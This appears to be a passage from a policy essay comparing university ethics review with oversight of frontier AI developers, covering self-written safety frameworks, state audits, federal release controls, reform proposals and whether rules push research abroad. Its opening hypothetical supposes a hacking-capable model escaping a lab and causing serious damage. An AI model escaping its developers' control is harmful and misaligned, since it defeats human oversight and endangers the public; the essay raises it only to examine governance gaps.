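Suppose a large developer, like the university laboratory whose committee demanded a sealed network, wants to train a model to exploit software flaws. Its safety framework might also call for a sealed network, but the company writes the framework. It does not have to describe the experiment to a state official or wait for permission before starting. If the model escapes and causes serious damage, the company must report the incident. In California, an employee who speaks up because she thinks the experiment is reckless has some legal protection.

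The Illinois audits come closest to outside review, because an auditor can look at what a company did as well as what it promised. But the audits are annual, so an experiment may be finished months before the auditor arrives. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. An auditor could therefore find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

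### Federal control over releases

The federal government has become more involved, mainly when companies want to release a model. Developers can submit models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body with a budget of $15 million, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that testing is voluntary and a company can withdraw at any time. On June 12, 2026, the government went further by issuing an export control directive against Fable 5, an Anthropic model. ARI reports that the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, and describes the result as a de facto licensing system. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* criticizes officials for blocking releases on unspecified criteria.

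For the companies, this may be stricter than anything a university committee does. But by the time a model is ready for release, the developer has already trained it and tested its dangerous abilities. A restriction on release protects the public from misuse of the finished product. It does little to prevent an accident in the laboratory or a theft from the developer's computers, and it does not cover experiments the company never meant to turn into a product.

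Several proposals would extend oversight further into AI laboratories. OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework on June 2, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In August, ARI (2026) proposed minimum federal standards for safety frameworks, independent compliance checks, and federal access to information about the automation of AI research and about models that companies use only internally. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. That power is the closest of these proposals to what an ethics committee does, but it would presumably apply to a few enormous projects and not to the thousands of smaller experiments that a large developer runs.

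Such a power would narrow the gap in review between universities and the largest companies. A researcher whose university had refused a dangerous project would have less reason to expect more lenient review at a frontier developer, but could still take the project to a smaller company.

### Whether AI rules drive work abroad

Companies often warn that regulation will push AI development to other countries. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2024, Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, from the EU because of unpredictable regulation. Meta kept the model out of the EU but did not move any research.

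The AI Act is a poor reason to move a laboratory. Kerasidou and colleagues note that it does not directly cover scientific research and that its duties fall mainly on those who develop and use AI systems. It also applies to systems sold in Europe wherever the company built them, so a developer that moved its researchers from Paris to San Francisco but kept its European customers would still have to comply. The state laws are similarly hard to escape by moving. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, applied to models deployed in the state as well as those developed there.

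Manus, a start-up founded in China that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on exports of advanced chips are a more likely explanation than any review of its experiments. The move shows that a small AI company can change countries quickly if it has a strong enough reason, such as access to money and chips, but it leaves open whether a safety rule could be reason enough.

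Convincing evidence that safety requirements move AI research abroad would be an experiment that a company or university stopped in one country because of such a requirement and resumed in another without it. An announcement of a new foreign office would not be enough, since companies also go abroad for engineers, electricity and tax breaks. Large developers already have staff in several countries, so they could move an experiment between offices, as Eli Lilly's partner moved his insulin work to France. If the model runs on remote computers, the researchers might not even need to travel. Moving an experiment this way would leave much less public evidence than moving a headquarters.

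The export control directive against Fable 5 suggests a limit on such moves. If the American government can restrict where a finished model goes, a developer that moved its work abroad for looser rules might have to leave its best models behind. That would matter little to a university team using a model that anyone can download.

An international agreement could in principle close the gap between countries, but the declarations of 2026 do not try to. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States,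 China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. For now, a company that signed the Paris Call could run the hacking experiment in any of the six countries without another signer's permission, and its promise to alert the others would apply only if something went seriously wrong.
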